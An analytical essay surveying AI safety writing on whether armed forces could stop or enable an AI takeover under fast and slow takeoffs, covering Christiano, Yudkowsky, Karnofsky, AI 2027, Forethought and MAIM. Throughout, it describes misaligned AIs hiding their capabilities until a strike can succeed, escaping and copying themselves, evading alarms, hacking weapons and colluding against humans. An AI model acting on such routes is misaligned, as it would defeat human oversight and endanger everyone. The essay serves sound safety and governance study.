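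A percentage doesn't show which forces AI runs either. An AI that ran 2 percent of the world's forces could do enormous damage if that share included the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, while one that ran half the world's supply trucks might do much less.

### Would the AIs act together?

Even if AI runs 64 percent of the world's forces, those forces belong to rival states and may run on different AI systems. An AI system that rebels alone faces all the others as well as the humans. In his 2023 talk, Christiano compared this situation to a human revolt or coup. The AIs all behave well as long as each expects the others to stay loyal, because rebelling would fail, but joining a rebellion becomes reasonable if each expects the others to rebel.

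Suppose that rebel AIs need more than half of all military strength to win, and that loyal AIs fight on the human side. If AI runs 40 percent of the forces, the rebels lose even if every AI joins them. At 64 percent, they need about 78 percent of the AI-run forces, and at 90 percent they need about 56 percent. The share of AI-run forces that must defect falls as AI runs more of the world's forces, which fits Christiano's view that peace becomes less stable as a joint takeover becomes easier.

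Christiano thought a hot war would make problems harder for humans to notice and correct, and would give cover for strange behaviour by AIs. A few AIs might then rebel because they expected to succeed, and the growing disorder would lead others to join. Armies would also be least willing to switch off their AI during a war.

A commenter on the 2019 essay doubted that AIs would go along with this. Those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. Likewise, all the world's leaders could launch coups at the same moment, but nobody expects them to. Another commenter replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement among themselves. Leaders today mostly have little to gain from a coup, whereas AIs might expect humans to take back control if the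 AIs wait.

The outcome might also differ between countries. One reader imagined AIs and their robot armies taking over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stayed loyal to humans. AI-run and human-run states would then continue to exist side by side.

At Christiano's talk, someone asked whether AIs might take over a single country first, such as North Korea. He thought some kind of local failure could be a valuable warning, although he would be surprised to see AIs take over a whole country. But if developers responded by training AIs not to repeat it, the AIs might learn that a rebellion has to be bigger.

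How likely AIs are to rebel together depends partly on how companies make them. Alexander reported Kokotajlo's guess that between three and ten companies would each train a large base model and adapt it for many uses. All copies of one model might then share the same values, whether they run missile defences or factories. If companies heavily retrained each copy for its own job, the copies might have different goals, and humans would have more room to bargain. Kokotajlo wasn't enthusiastic about encouraging such differences as a safety measure, because too many other assumptions would have to hold.

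### Four accounts of where the force comes from

The scenario by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, depended least on humans having already automated their armies. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies into a world that AI has not yet changed much. The copies produce decades of innovation in months, and the staff watching them struggle to follow what is happening.

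Alex eventually has reason to seize control of whatever determines its rewards. It might take over a data centre by force and defend it, or take hostages and make them enter high scores. Cotra didn't specify which weapons Alex would use, but it has designed robots and chips for Magma, so it could gain physical power without a defence ministry's help. She chose a rapid takeoff partly to keep the story simple. She thought companies were more likely to improve their models over many years of use, but she wasn't convinced this would be much safer.

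Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he used rough estimates of 10^30 computing operations to train the first human-level AI and 10^14 operations a second to run it. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

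These copies would have no bodies, and humans could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers were. Karnofsky therefore thought the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a protected site where they could run servers, do research and build military equipment. Defending it might be fairly easy if AIs already operated many drones. He thought they would probably operate drones and military aircraft by then, but he did not think this was strictly necessary. They could also recruit human allies to buy the property, or make a deal with a government.

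Restricting the number of AIs would not remove the danger. A single escaped AI could rent computers and multiply, so Shulman, quoted by Karnofsky, described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The escaped AI would have no army waiting for it, so it would depend more on secrecy and human helpers.

Shulman discussed several routes to takeover on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, including threats with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, mechanical armies and deals with cooperative countries. He particularly stressed hacking. By the time an AI is using robots to shoot people, it has already done many things it was not supposed to do, so it must have escaped human control earlier. An automated army would help the AIs in these scenarios, but they could build one themselves or get help from a friendly state.

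He also gave a reason to worry about how people use the time they have. In a passage quoted in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, he recalled that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible takeover at 10 percent, partly because he had expected much more time to prepare before powerful AI arrived.

Alexander relied most on the handover. In his stories, humans gradually give AIs control of the economy and perhaps the military, and the AIs may never openly rebel. Human forces still matter for a while because they can do enough damage to make a war not worth fighting, but this protection disappears as the AIs become richer, more numerous and better armed. Alexander expected the whole struggle to take three or four years. As the example shows, that may be rather short for armies to hand over most of their forces.

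### Wouldn't governments stop it?

A company that runs hundreds of millions of AIs and starts building armed robots would presumably attract attention. Governments don't normally let companies have private armies, and rival governments would be watching too. One reply to Karnofsky, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, criticized him for leaving out geopolitics. Countries would compete fiercely for chips, raw materials and territory, and some might see a world dominated by a single AI power as a near-existential threat. Kokotajlo had described a similar argument in 2019, that coalitions would form to balance the power of whoever was ahead, but he disagreed with it.

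Karnofsky answered that authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. The headquarters would officially belong to humans, and the AIs might appear to be working hard for their employer. Even if a government could tell that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly, it might not know how serious the threat was. By then the AIs might have enough weapons and human allies to do serious damage to an attacker, as many small countries do today. He expected some warning signs, but pointed out that people in civil wars can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. He thought a balance of power would not help if the AIs on every side cooperated against humans.

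This answer is only partly convincing. A factory that builds thousands of military robots is harder to hide than a few rented servers, and governments have inspectors, spies and satellites. The objection is fairly strong against an AI that has to build its own army, especially if the work takes years.

This argument is much weaker against the handover, because the robot army then belongs to the government. A law against private armies doesn't cover the defence ministry's drones. Governments watch one another because they fear their rivals, and the same fear gives them a reason to automate. They may also need AI to keep watch, as Christiano expected. Governments could still limit the danger by keeping some forces and communications that work without AI, or by agreeing with their rivals to slow down. Alexander hoped for such treaties, though his comparison with the Native Americans suggests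 they would be hard to reach.

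## Whether armies would matter even in a slow takeoff, 2019–2025

Keeping some forces free of AI is worthwhile only if armed forces can still affect the outcome. Yudkowsky doubted they could. He thought a mind far more capable than any human one would defeat the world's armies whether it had developed in a week or a decade. If he was right, a large enough gap in ability makes armies irrelevant by itself, and takeoff speed matters less than the earlier debates suggested.

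### Normal growth, then sudden death

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, then discussed it with him in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what people would see before a takeover. Christiano expected economic growth to speed up over several years first, so everyone would notice that something extraordinary was happening. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds".

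He gave two main reasons for expecting so little warning. The first was regulation. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds almost nothing to the economy if approval still takes years, and he thought much of the economy worked like this. The second was that a misaligned AI would hold back until it was sure of success. It would do nothing suspicious while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, then strike once it could hide everything, so its behaviour would change suddenly even if its ability rose smoothly.

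Some invented numbers show how sharp that change could be. Suppose a takeover requires 50 secret steps and fails if any one is discovered. An AI with a 95 percent chance of hiding each step would get through all 50 about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it would succeed about 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it would succeed about 95 percent of the time.

Alexander gives a similar example in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. An AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less intelligent. To everyone else, progress looks slow and then takeoff looks sudden.

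A defence ministry might therefore never see a small AI rebellion before a large one. Yudkowsky compared this to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which did not need to follow a smaller attack with a single light aircraft. But his argument assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately. Human plotters often act too soon, and if the world contains thousands of AIs of varying ability, some of the weaker ones may do the same.

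Yudkowsky did not think a slower takeoff would save anyone. He imagined a fairly crude AI that persuades voters in several rich countries to open their borders and build more houses, doubling world output over four years. A real general intelligence arrives after that and, in his words, "everyone still dies". He said the same of a world where dozens of companies compete and progress comes from many small innovations. These are his clearest statements that his conclusion did not depend on speed, though he put off explaining how the competitive world would end.

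Christiano's essay had raised a military objection to this view. If an advanced AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have built a weaker AI earlier for less money, gained a large military advantage from it and used that to take the owner's resources. Yudkowsky answered that the AI to worry about was one that had improved itself explosively and acquired nanotechnology, and that the AI of six months earlier would not have 95 percent of the nanotechnology. Christiano thought that if one system could take off in a day, a system from years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

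Yudkowsky relied on a sudden jump after all to explain why an army with slightly older AI could not stop the newest one. But he also doubted that the rivals could control their own AIs. If they can't, an army that uses those AIs gives humans no protection, with or without a sudden jump.

### An attack that lasts a second

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, listed 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In one, he claimed that a sufficiently powerful mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". His example was again nanotechnology, which he offered as a lower bound on what such a mind could achieve. In the version published by his institute, MIRI, he writes that losing to such a mind would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dying within the same second.

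That second is the length of the attack. Even if the takeoff before it had lasted ten years and the preparations another two, the attack would be over before any general heard about it. Nuclear deterrence relies on submarines and other forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate, but they could not retaliate if their crews died at the same moment as everyone else.

Armed forces would therefore have to act while the AI was still preparing, and their chances would depend on how much evidence the preparations left. An AI that needed one unwitting helper and a few deliveries would leave few traces, while one that needed ten years of experiments in a hundred laboratories would give spies and inspectors many more opportunities to detect it.

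*AGI ruin* also describes a problem that would outlast a successful intervention. Yudkowsky expected that, two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Computers and software would keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups could follow. A government that sent soldiers to the leading laboratory could therefore gain only a couple of years. An army can do a lot in that time, but it would have to watch a growing number of places.

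### Three years of dependence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, tells a much slower story. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's fictional AI takes about three years to become a superintelligence and then about a week to develop molecular tools.

The company Galvanic trains the AI, Sable, and runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to solve mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need at least fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. During the night, Sable's reasoning changes so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer recognise it, and Sable begins to plan its escape. It later steals a copy of itself and obtains 2,000 chips on which it can run unobserved.

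Then its progress stalls, because further training would change its goals and it does not understand its own mind well enough to redesign it by hand. For most of the story it has to work with what humans have already built.

| Stage | What Sable relies on |
|---|---|
| About the first five months | Stolen and earned money, human helpers, criminals, lobbyists and a few robots |
| The next six months | A pandemic that it secretly causes, and human dependence on its copies for treatment |
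| The next two years | Humanoid robots that replace dead workers |
| After about three years | A breakthrough in understanding itself, then superintelligence and molecular machines |

In SuperSummary's account, Sable neither fights nor commands an army. The military matters mainly because it has its own AI laboratories, some of which Sable cannot sabotage because they have no connection to outside networks. Since a competitor might build another powerful AI, Sable looks for ways to weaken human control without destroying the infrastructure it needs.

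Speed does not protect Sable, because an army that needs 30 days to respond could have done so about 36 times during those three years. Secrecy protects it at first, and later people need it too much to turn it off. By then every suitable chip in the world is running copies of Sable to design treatments for individual patients. If a government discovered the truth and bombed the data centres, it would destroy its citizens' best hope of a cure.

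Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this much secrecy implausible. Intelligence agencies in the story detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic, even after years. Kraus has a good point, because the agencies have three years to correct their mistake and Sable has to stay lucky or careful throughout.

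Yudkowsky and Soares do not present the details as predictions. They compare the situation to playing against the chess program Stockfish, whose opponent can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. However, chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI that has just escaped has no weapons or factories. A strong program can beat an amateur after giving up a knight, but not after giving up all its pieces.

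The book also compares humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The regiment would lose because its enemy already has modern weapons. It would do far better against a few hundred unarmed modern engineers, even though they know how such weapons work. Both comparisons show that a gap in ability can be decisive, but the AI still has to turn its knowledge into physical power.

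*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's website, argues that extra time would help only if humanity used it to change course. A superintelligence that found one route blocked would try another, perhaps founding a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. The article concludes that the realistic time to stop a superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

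That conclusion gives armies a possible role before a takeoff. Kraus reports that the authors want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. If a country refused to comply, other governments might have to decide whether to use force.

### Whether the slow story needs a jump

Clara Collier's review of the book in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, described the intelligence explosion as part of MIRI's worldview and key to its case. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disputed this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the discussion of his post, Collier accepted that "foom" had been too strong a word, but she still thought the story made sense only if there was a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, because Sable acquires new abilities and desires overnight.

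Collier seems right about the story as the book tells it. If earlier, clumsier AIs had tried to escape, companies and governments would have had practice catching them. The three years after Sable's escape give them much less practice, because Sable is already good at hiding. So a long takeover can still depend on a short and surprising jump at the start.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for such a jump in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expected it to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a human brain, not from larger versions of existing language models. If he is right, governments could spend years learning to manage language models and still be unprepared for the AI that takes over. By then, they might also have used language models to automate their armed forces, so even an AI that took off in weeks could find a great deal of military equipment to hack.

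### Small forces with local allies

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that one side could win without a sudden jump in AI resembles Shulman and Armstrong's point about short leads. If AI made weapons research twenty times as fast, a country one year behind would be twenty years behind by today's standards. Both arguments have the same limits, since secrets leak and manufacturing takes time.

In 2020 Kokotajlo developed the comparison with Cortés and Pizarro, and added Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had better technology than their opponents, but their advantage was much smaller than a modern army's over a cavalry regiment. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI with modest advantages in technology and cunning might also defeat opponents with far greater resources.

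But the local help that Bostrom's readers had mentioned was enormous. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought alongside Cortés against the Aztec capital, and Pizarro found an empire that had just been through a civil war. Smallpox had also killed many people. In addition, failed expeditions are less famous than successful ones.

The conquistadors therefore offer weak support for the idea that an AI could ignore existing armies. They won largely by recruiting some local armies to fight others. An AI that copied them would have to find governments or factions that wanted its help, which might be easy in a divided, heavily armed world.

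### The time it takes to test an idea

Without such allies, an AI needs another source of physical power. If it can't invent one quickly, it still depends on human industry, and on armed forces to protect that industry or at least leave it alone.

*AGI ruin* gives "diamondoid bacteria", hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves, as an example of a quick invention. In 2023 a physicist who writes under the name titotal found that laboratory work on building with single atoms was still very far from producing such machines. Yudkowsky usually answers that a superintelligence would have many other options. He also pointed out that critics had once doubted whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that this doubt was heard less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 is a good reason not to declare a scientific problem insoluble, but predicting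 a protein's shape is much easier than building a self-copying machine.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to make the objection more precise. An agent chooses which hypothesis to test next. With probability β, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

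β + (1 − β)r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The formula then gives the following results.

| Share of hypotheses that work (r) | Tests per success, ordinary agent | Tests per success, superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.10 | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.11 | 8.3 times |

Luuk calls the result the fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence saves little time when most ideas work and a lot when few do, but even then the superintelligent agent needs at least one test for each success. Suppose an invention requires a hundred discoveries, one after another, and each test takes a week. In the bottom row, the ordinary agent needs almost eighteen years and the superintelligent one about two. The advantage is enormous, but two years is not a fast takeoff, and an army could respond many times in that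 period.

Luuk adds that uncertainty makes intelligence valuable but also limits how quickly an intelligent agent can succeed. An agent that could always pick the right hypothesis would already know most of what it was trying to find out.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than it appears in the table. It can't exceed nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), but that limit depends on the values chosen for the two agents. If the ordinary agent's β were 0.001, the limit would be 900. The requirement of one test per success is more important, though it assumes that the agent runs one test at a time and can't devise a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the model leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone, and that purely digital research can avoid the dilemma because its tests may take very little time.

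Compulsory approvals can slow even digital work. In Luuk's simulations, they reduced the superintelligent agent's speed-up from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. An agent that wastes little time on bad ideas loses proportionately more when it has to wait for permission. Luuk therefore recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action. Armed forces already use such safeguards for nuclear weapons, but could lose much of this protection by removing the safeguards to let AI act faster.

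Kraus summarises several replies by Yudkowsky and Soares to the argument from experiments. A superintelligence would use advanced simulations and learn as much as possible from existing data. It would design its technology with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. In the Sable story, the superintelligence's machines are so tiny that it can run many quick experiments at once.

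A design with a generous margin can work without being tested first. Nobody had tested the type of atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima, because its designers were confident that such a simple mechanism would work. But enriching the uranium for it took enormous plants and tens of thousands of workers. An AI that needed factories on that scale would also need soldiers to defend them, or people who did not realise what they were making.

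### What needs speed and what needs ability

The claim that armies are irrelevant combines several conclusions, which depend on speed and ability to different degrees.

| Conclusion | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Does it need a large gap in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| An army is too late even if humans notice the AI at once | Yes | No |
| Humans get little warning of an attack | No, if the AI can hide | Yes, at least in deception |
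| Rival armies have no comparable AI to help them | Yes, compared with the leader's head start | No, since the head start creates the gap |
| An AI with advanced weapons of its own can defeat every army | No | Yes |
| An AI can do without existing armies from the start | Yes, and it must also build things quickly | Yes |
| An AI can win by recruiting existing armies | No | A modest gap may be enough |

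Yudkowsky's view is most convincing for an AI that already has weapons far beyond ours. Whether it took a week or ten years to get those weapons makes no difference to the soldiers who face it. But in a gradual takeoff, such an AI appears only after years in which less capable AIs can plan, hack and persuade but can't yet replace human industry. If one of those AIs tried to take over then, existing armies could be its most dangerous opponents or its most useful allies.

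## Automated forces in scenarios and strategy, 2025–2026

A government could willingly give an AI control of an existing army, so the AI wouldn't have to seize one. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three other writers published AI 2027, a story in which the American and Chinese governments both do this. In the story, AI takes over slowly even though takeoff is fairly fast.

### The race ending of AI 2027

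The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to speed up the research that produces the next one. In March 2027 it has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply, and by December it has a superintelligence. That nine-month pace falls between a hard takeoff and a gradual one. The writers thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

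The story splits in two in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it.

| Date | The AIs | Armed forces and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Useful assistants for programming and research | The Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber work and data analysis, but its own bureaucracy slows it down |
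| February 2027 | Nearly as good as the best human hackers | China steals an AI, and American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little immediate damage |
| August 2027 | They do most AI research | The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres |
| December 2027 | Superintelligent | American military leaders can consult the AI directly |
| 2028 | Far beyond human geniuses in every field | Both militaries take humans out of the loop, and new factories reach a million robots a month |
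| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs strike a secret bargain | Both countries have swarms of tiny drones and new missiles |
| Mid-2030 | A single AI serves the goals of both | The AI attacks humanity |

In the earlier accounts by Christiano and Alexander, armies hand over their forces while AI is still improving. In this scenario, most of the handover comes after the takeoff, and the generals agree to it because a superintelligence advises them to. A takeoff of less than a year therefore doesn't make armies useless to an AI, though it may have to wait for the handover.

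In AI 2027, the American superintelligence Agent-5 tells commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying drones, missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist them within a few months. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Each warning comes true once the other side believes its own AI, the kind of self-fulfilling prophecy Hanson worried about in 2008. AI 2027 suggests the story would still make sense without superhuman persuasion, if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A short summary of the scenario explains that getting humans to deploy the AI widely is not very difficult, because they already wanted to.

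In AI 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup as early as December 2027, but it waits because humans could probably still shut it down. It attacks two and a half years later. That leaves a government plenty of time to respond, although by then its advisers, and increasingly its weapons, are AIs.

The government also has a good opportunity to stop Agent-4 before the takeoff ends. The researchers report their suspicions in September 2027, a whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and AI 2027 suggests that humans still have a plausible chance of keeping control until the end of December. That leaves about three months to stop Agent-4, which would not require soldiers. But a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind and they fear what a rival could do with AI.

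Armies do not decide the final attack. By then, the American and Chinese AIs have replaced themselves with a joint successor, which humans believe is part of a peace treaty. The successor secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines, some of whom might otherwise have retaliated.

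The robots matter less for the attack itself than for replacing human workers beforehand. If the AI had killed everyone in December 2027, it would have had nobody to run its power stations, mines and chip factories. By 2030, robots can do that work. The scenario estimates that the robot economy could double in about a year even without human help. If robot production grew at that rate from a million a month at the end of 2028, the factories would make roughly another thirty million robots by the middle of 2030. Most would build and dig rather than fight. The AI gains mainly industrial capacity from the arms race, which gives both governments a reason to build these factories quickly and waive the usual rules.

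That growth rate is one of the more doubtful parts of the story. The writers point out that countries switched from making cars to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make another car factory, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. If the build-up took ten years, the AI would have to deceive humans and keep them alive for much longer.

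### When soldiers can't refuse

An automated army could also help human plotters stage a coup, because the soldiers they need today can refuse to take part. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that replacing soldiers with machines could remove this check, since a robot can be completely loyal to one person.

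Forethought considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, planning and hacking. It describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and says AI could also help with traditional coups.

| Route to a coup | Who might use it | Must the army already have autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons put one leader's orders above the law | A head of state or senior officer | Yes |
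| The weapons are secretly loyal to an outsider | The head of an AI company | Yes |
| Someone hacks the weapons | Anyone with far better hacking AI than everyone else | Yes |
| Someone secretly builds a new force | A company head, head of state or senior officer | No |
| A conventional coup, or the gradual removal of checks on a leader | Officers or a head of state | No |

The army doesn't have to be fully automated even for the first three. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion has up to about a thousand soldiers, so a robot force equal to 2 percent of a million-strong army would be at least twenty battalions. An AI trying to take over the whole world would need much more than this, because other countries have their own armies and little reason not to intervene.

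Hacking a large number of military machines at once would be difficult if they all ran different software. But Forethought worries that one company's AI might become so much better than the rest that it designs most of a country's weapons. If it had to work quickly, it might reuse the same code, and a few flaws would then be enough to compromise most of the weapons.

A plotter could also do without robots. In one of Forethought's examples, human soldiers still do the fighting, but their officers rely on AI for advice, and most use the same system because it is the best available. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An officer who might have resisted now thinks he would be alone. Coups have often depended on this impression of inevitability, and more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A president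 with exclusive access to superhuman political advice might take control without a military coup. He could win elections, prosecute his opponents selectively and find legal ways around the courts until nobody could stop him.

The secret build-up is harder to believe. Forethought imagines a company whose AI invents years of new technology in months. The company earns trillions of dollars, builds factories and general-purpose robots, and then orders the robots to make tiny drones that attack key military and government officials. The drones don't have to defeat the army in battle, so the company needs far fewer of them. But it can keep the plan secret only if machines do the physical work as well as the thinking, because human employees might talk.

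Forethought doesn't commit to a takeoff speed. A fast takeoff could put one project so far ahead that nobody outside it could check its AI for hidden loyalties or match its hackers. A slow one would give armies more years to buy autonomous weapons. The speed therefore affects which kind of coup is easiest, but some kind of coup is possible at any speed.

In a coup of this sort, the AI does what a human has told it to do, so the coup is not an AI takeover. But Forethought regards the two threats as similar. In both cases, people build superhuman AI, which then seizes power either for itself or for a small group. It could use mostly the same routes, and some of the same precautions would help, such as auditing AI systems for hidden goals.

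A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought thinks that if plotters used a secretly misaligned AI, their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A dictator who had replaced all his soldiers with robots would have nobody left to fight them. The robots' obedience wouldn't be strong evidence that the AI was aligned, since a misaligned AI might obey him while a human ruler was useful for dealing with foreign governments.

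Forethought recommends several safeguards, including AI that obeys the law, weapons from more than one supplier, and a command structure in which no single person controls enough machines for a coup. The first is awkward for an army because a machine that replaced soldiers who refuse illegal orders would sometimes have to disobey an officer who insisted that his order was legal. Many people would be reluctant to trust a machine with that decision, and those worried about misaligned AI have even more reason to be. Dividing command among several people avoids this difficulty, and it would also make things harder for an AI that had deceived or impersonated only one of them.

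### Attacking a rival's project

These safeguards work inside one country. Other governments might use their own armed forces against an AI project they feared, if they had time.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three camps that disagree partly over how fast AI will improve. The "dominance" camp expects AI to take over AI research soon, after which even a small lead keeps growing until the leader can easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about the pace but thinks humans will lose control of the AI. The "replacement" camp expects slower progress and no military technology that lets one country prevail over all the others, so only in its view would existing armies stay relevant for long.

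In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the dominance camp's assumptions for the sake of argument. They concluded that a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. If capability rose gradually, other states could keep up by building their own AI, or could see that they were losing and intervene before the leader's advantage became decisive.

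The leading country may never get far ahead if foreign spies can steal its research, but if they can't, a rival may decide to attack. Katzke and Futerman thought a rival might choose a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited too. They doubted that a country could avoid an attack by hiding its project, because the project would need enormous amounts of electricity and many chips and researchers.

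They also pointed out that an AI that advanced fast enough to defeat the world's armies would be harder to control. Methods that worked on one version might fail on the next, and there would be little time to develop new ones. The state that wins such a race may therefore create an AI that its own army can't stop either.

Katzke and Futerman thought the states involved should prefer not to race. They illustrated this with a game in which two states score 10 each if neither races and 1 each if both do, while a state that races alone scores 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so it requires very little trust. However, the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9 instead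 of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts less weight on trust and proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that seems about to produce a superintelligence. According to AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the paper, if the builder keeps control of its AI, it can threaten its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI can threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, which makes foreign armed forces a possible defence against AI takeover.

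*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Its historical examples include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Those programmes lasted for years, so the saboteurs had time to look for weak points and try again.

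A saboteur would have less time in a takeoff like the one in AI 2027. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from automated programming to superintelligence, and each act of sabotage sets it back a month. The project never finishes if its rival can strike every month, but it finishes in about a year if the rival needs three months to prepare each strike. In a one-week takeoff, the rival would not have time for a single strike.

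The threat behind MAIM may stop working once a rival builds a superintelligence, which might be able to protect itself and disable its enemies' weapons. Nuclear deterrence has no such deadline, because a submarine can still retaliate after a first strike. States relying on MAIM therefore have to act while the outcome is still uncertain, and they need to know how close a rival is. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what the AI inside it can do. In AI 2027, only people at OpenBrain, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know the full abilities of the AI that China steals.

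In the story, the president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft in February 2027. They do no serious immediate damage, because much of China's computing power is already at a site with no outside connections. The remaining option is to bomb the site, but it is at the largest nuclear power plant in the world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence will depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

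Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics of MAIM that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They are probably right that a government would want to act if it understood what was happening. But it could act only if takeoff were slow enough for an attack and visible enough to justify one. Both MAIM and the intervention that Katzke and Futerman describe depend on such a takeoff.

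Bombing a data centre can stop a project, but it doesn't remove copies of an AI that have already escaped. The intelligence agencies in AI 2027 worry that a rogue AI might flee to a foreign adversary and ask for protection. If it offered that country better weapons in return, the country's army might defend the AI instead of helping to destroy it.

### How much war machines do now

Both the coup routes and AI 2027 assume that armies will eventually let machines fight without human approval. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects this to happen slowly. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he used a term from Chinese scholars, "battlefield singularity", for the point at which fighting becomes too fast for humans to follow and machines make most of the decisions. He thought getting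 there might take several decades.

Machines already make such decisions in a few narrow cases. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air and missile defences that can shoot down incoming threats automatically once a person has switched that mode on. They have seldom used this mode in war, and there have been accidents, including friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot missile batteries in 2003.

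Tens of thousands of drones are on the front lines in Ukraine, but Scharre said that people steer most of them by remote control and that they don't really cooperate with one another. He thought the big change would come when thousands of drones could coordinate their own attacks. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because a human commander can't give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, but a swarm could operate without those units.

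A remote-controlled drone's pilot is not on board, so an AI that hacked the control link could take the pilot's place. But people still have to charge, arm and launch the drone, and many drones fly only once. An AI that seized every drone in the air would have a dangerous weapon for perhaps half an hour. To keep fighting, it would need the ground crews or robots to replace them.

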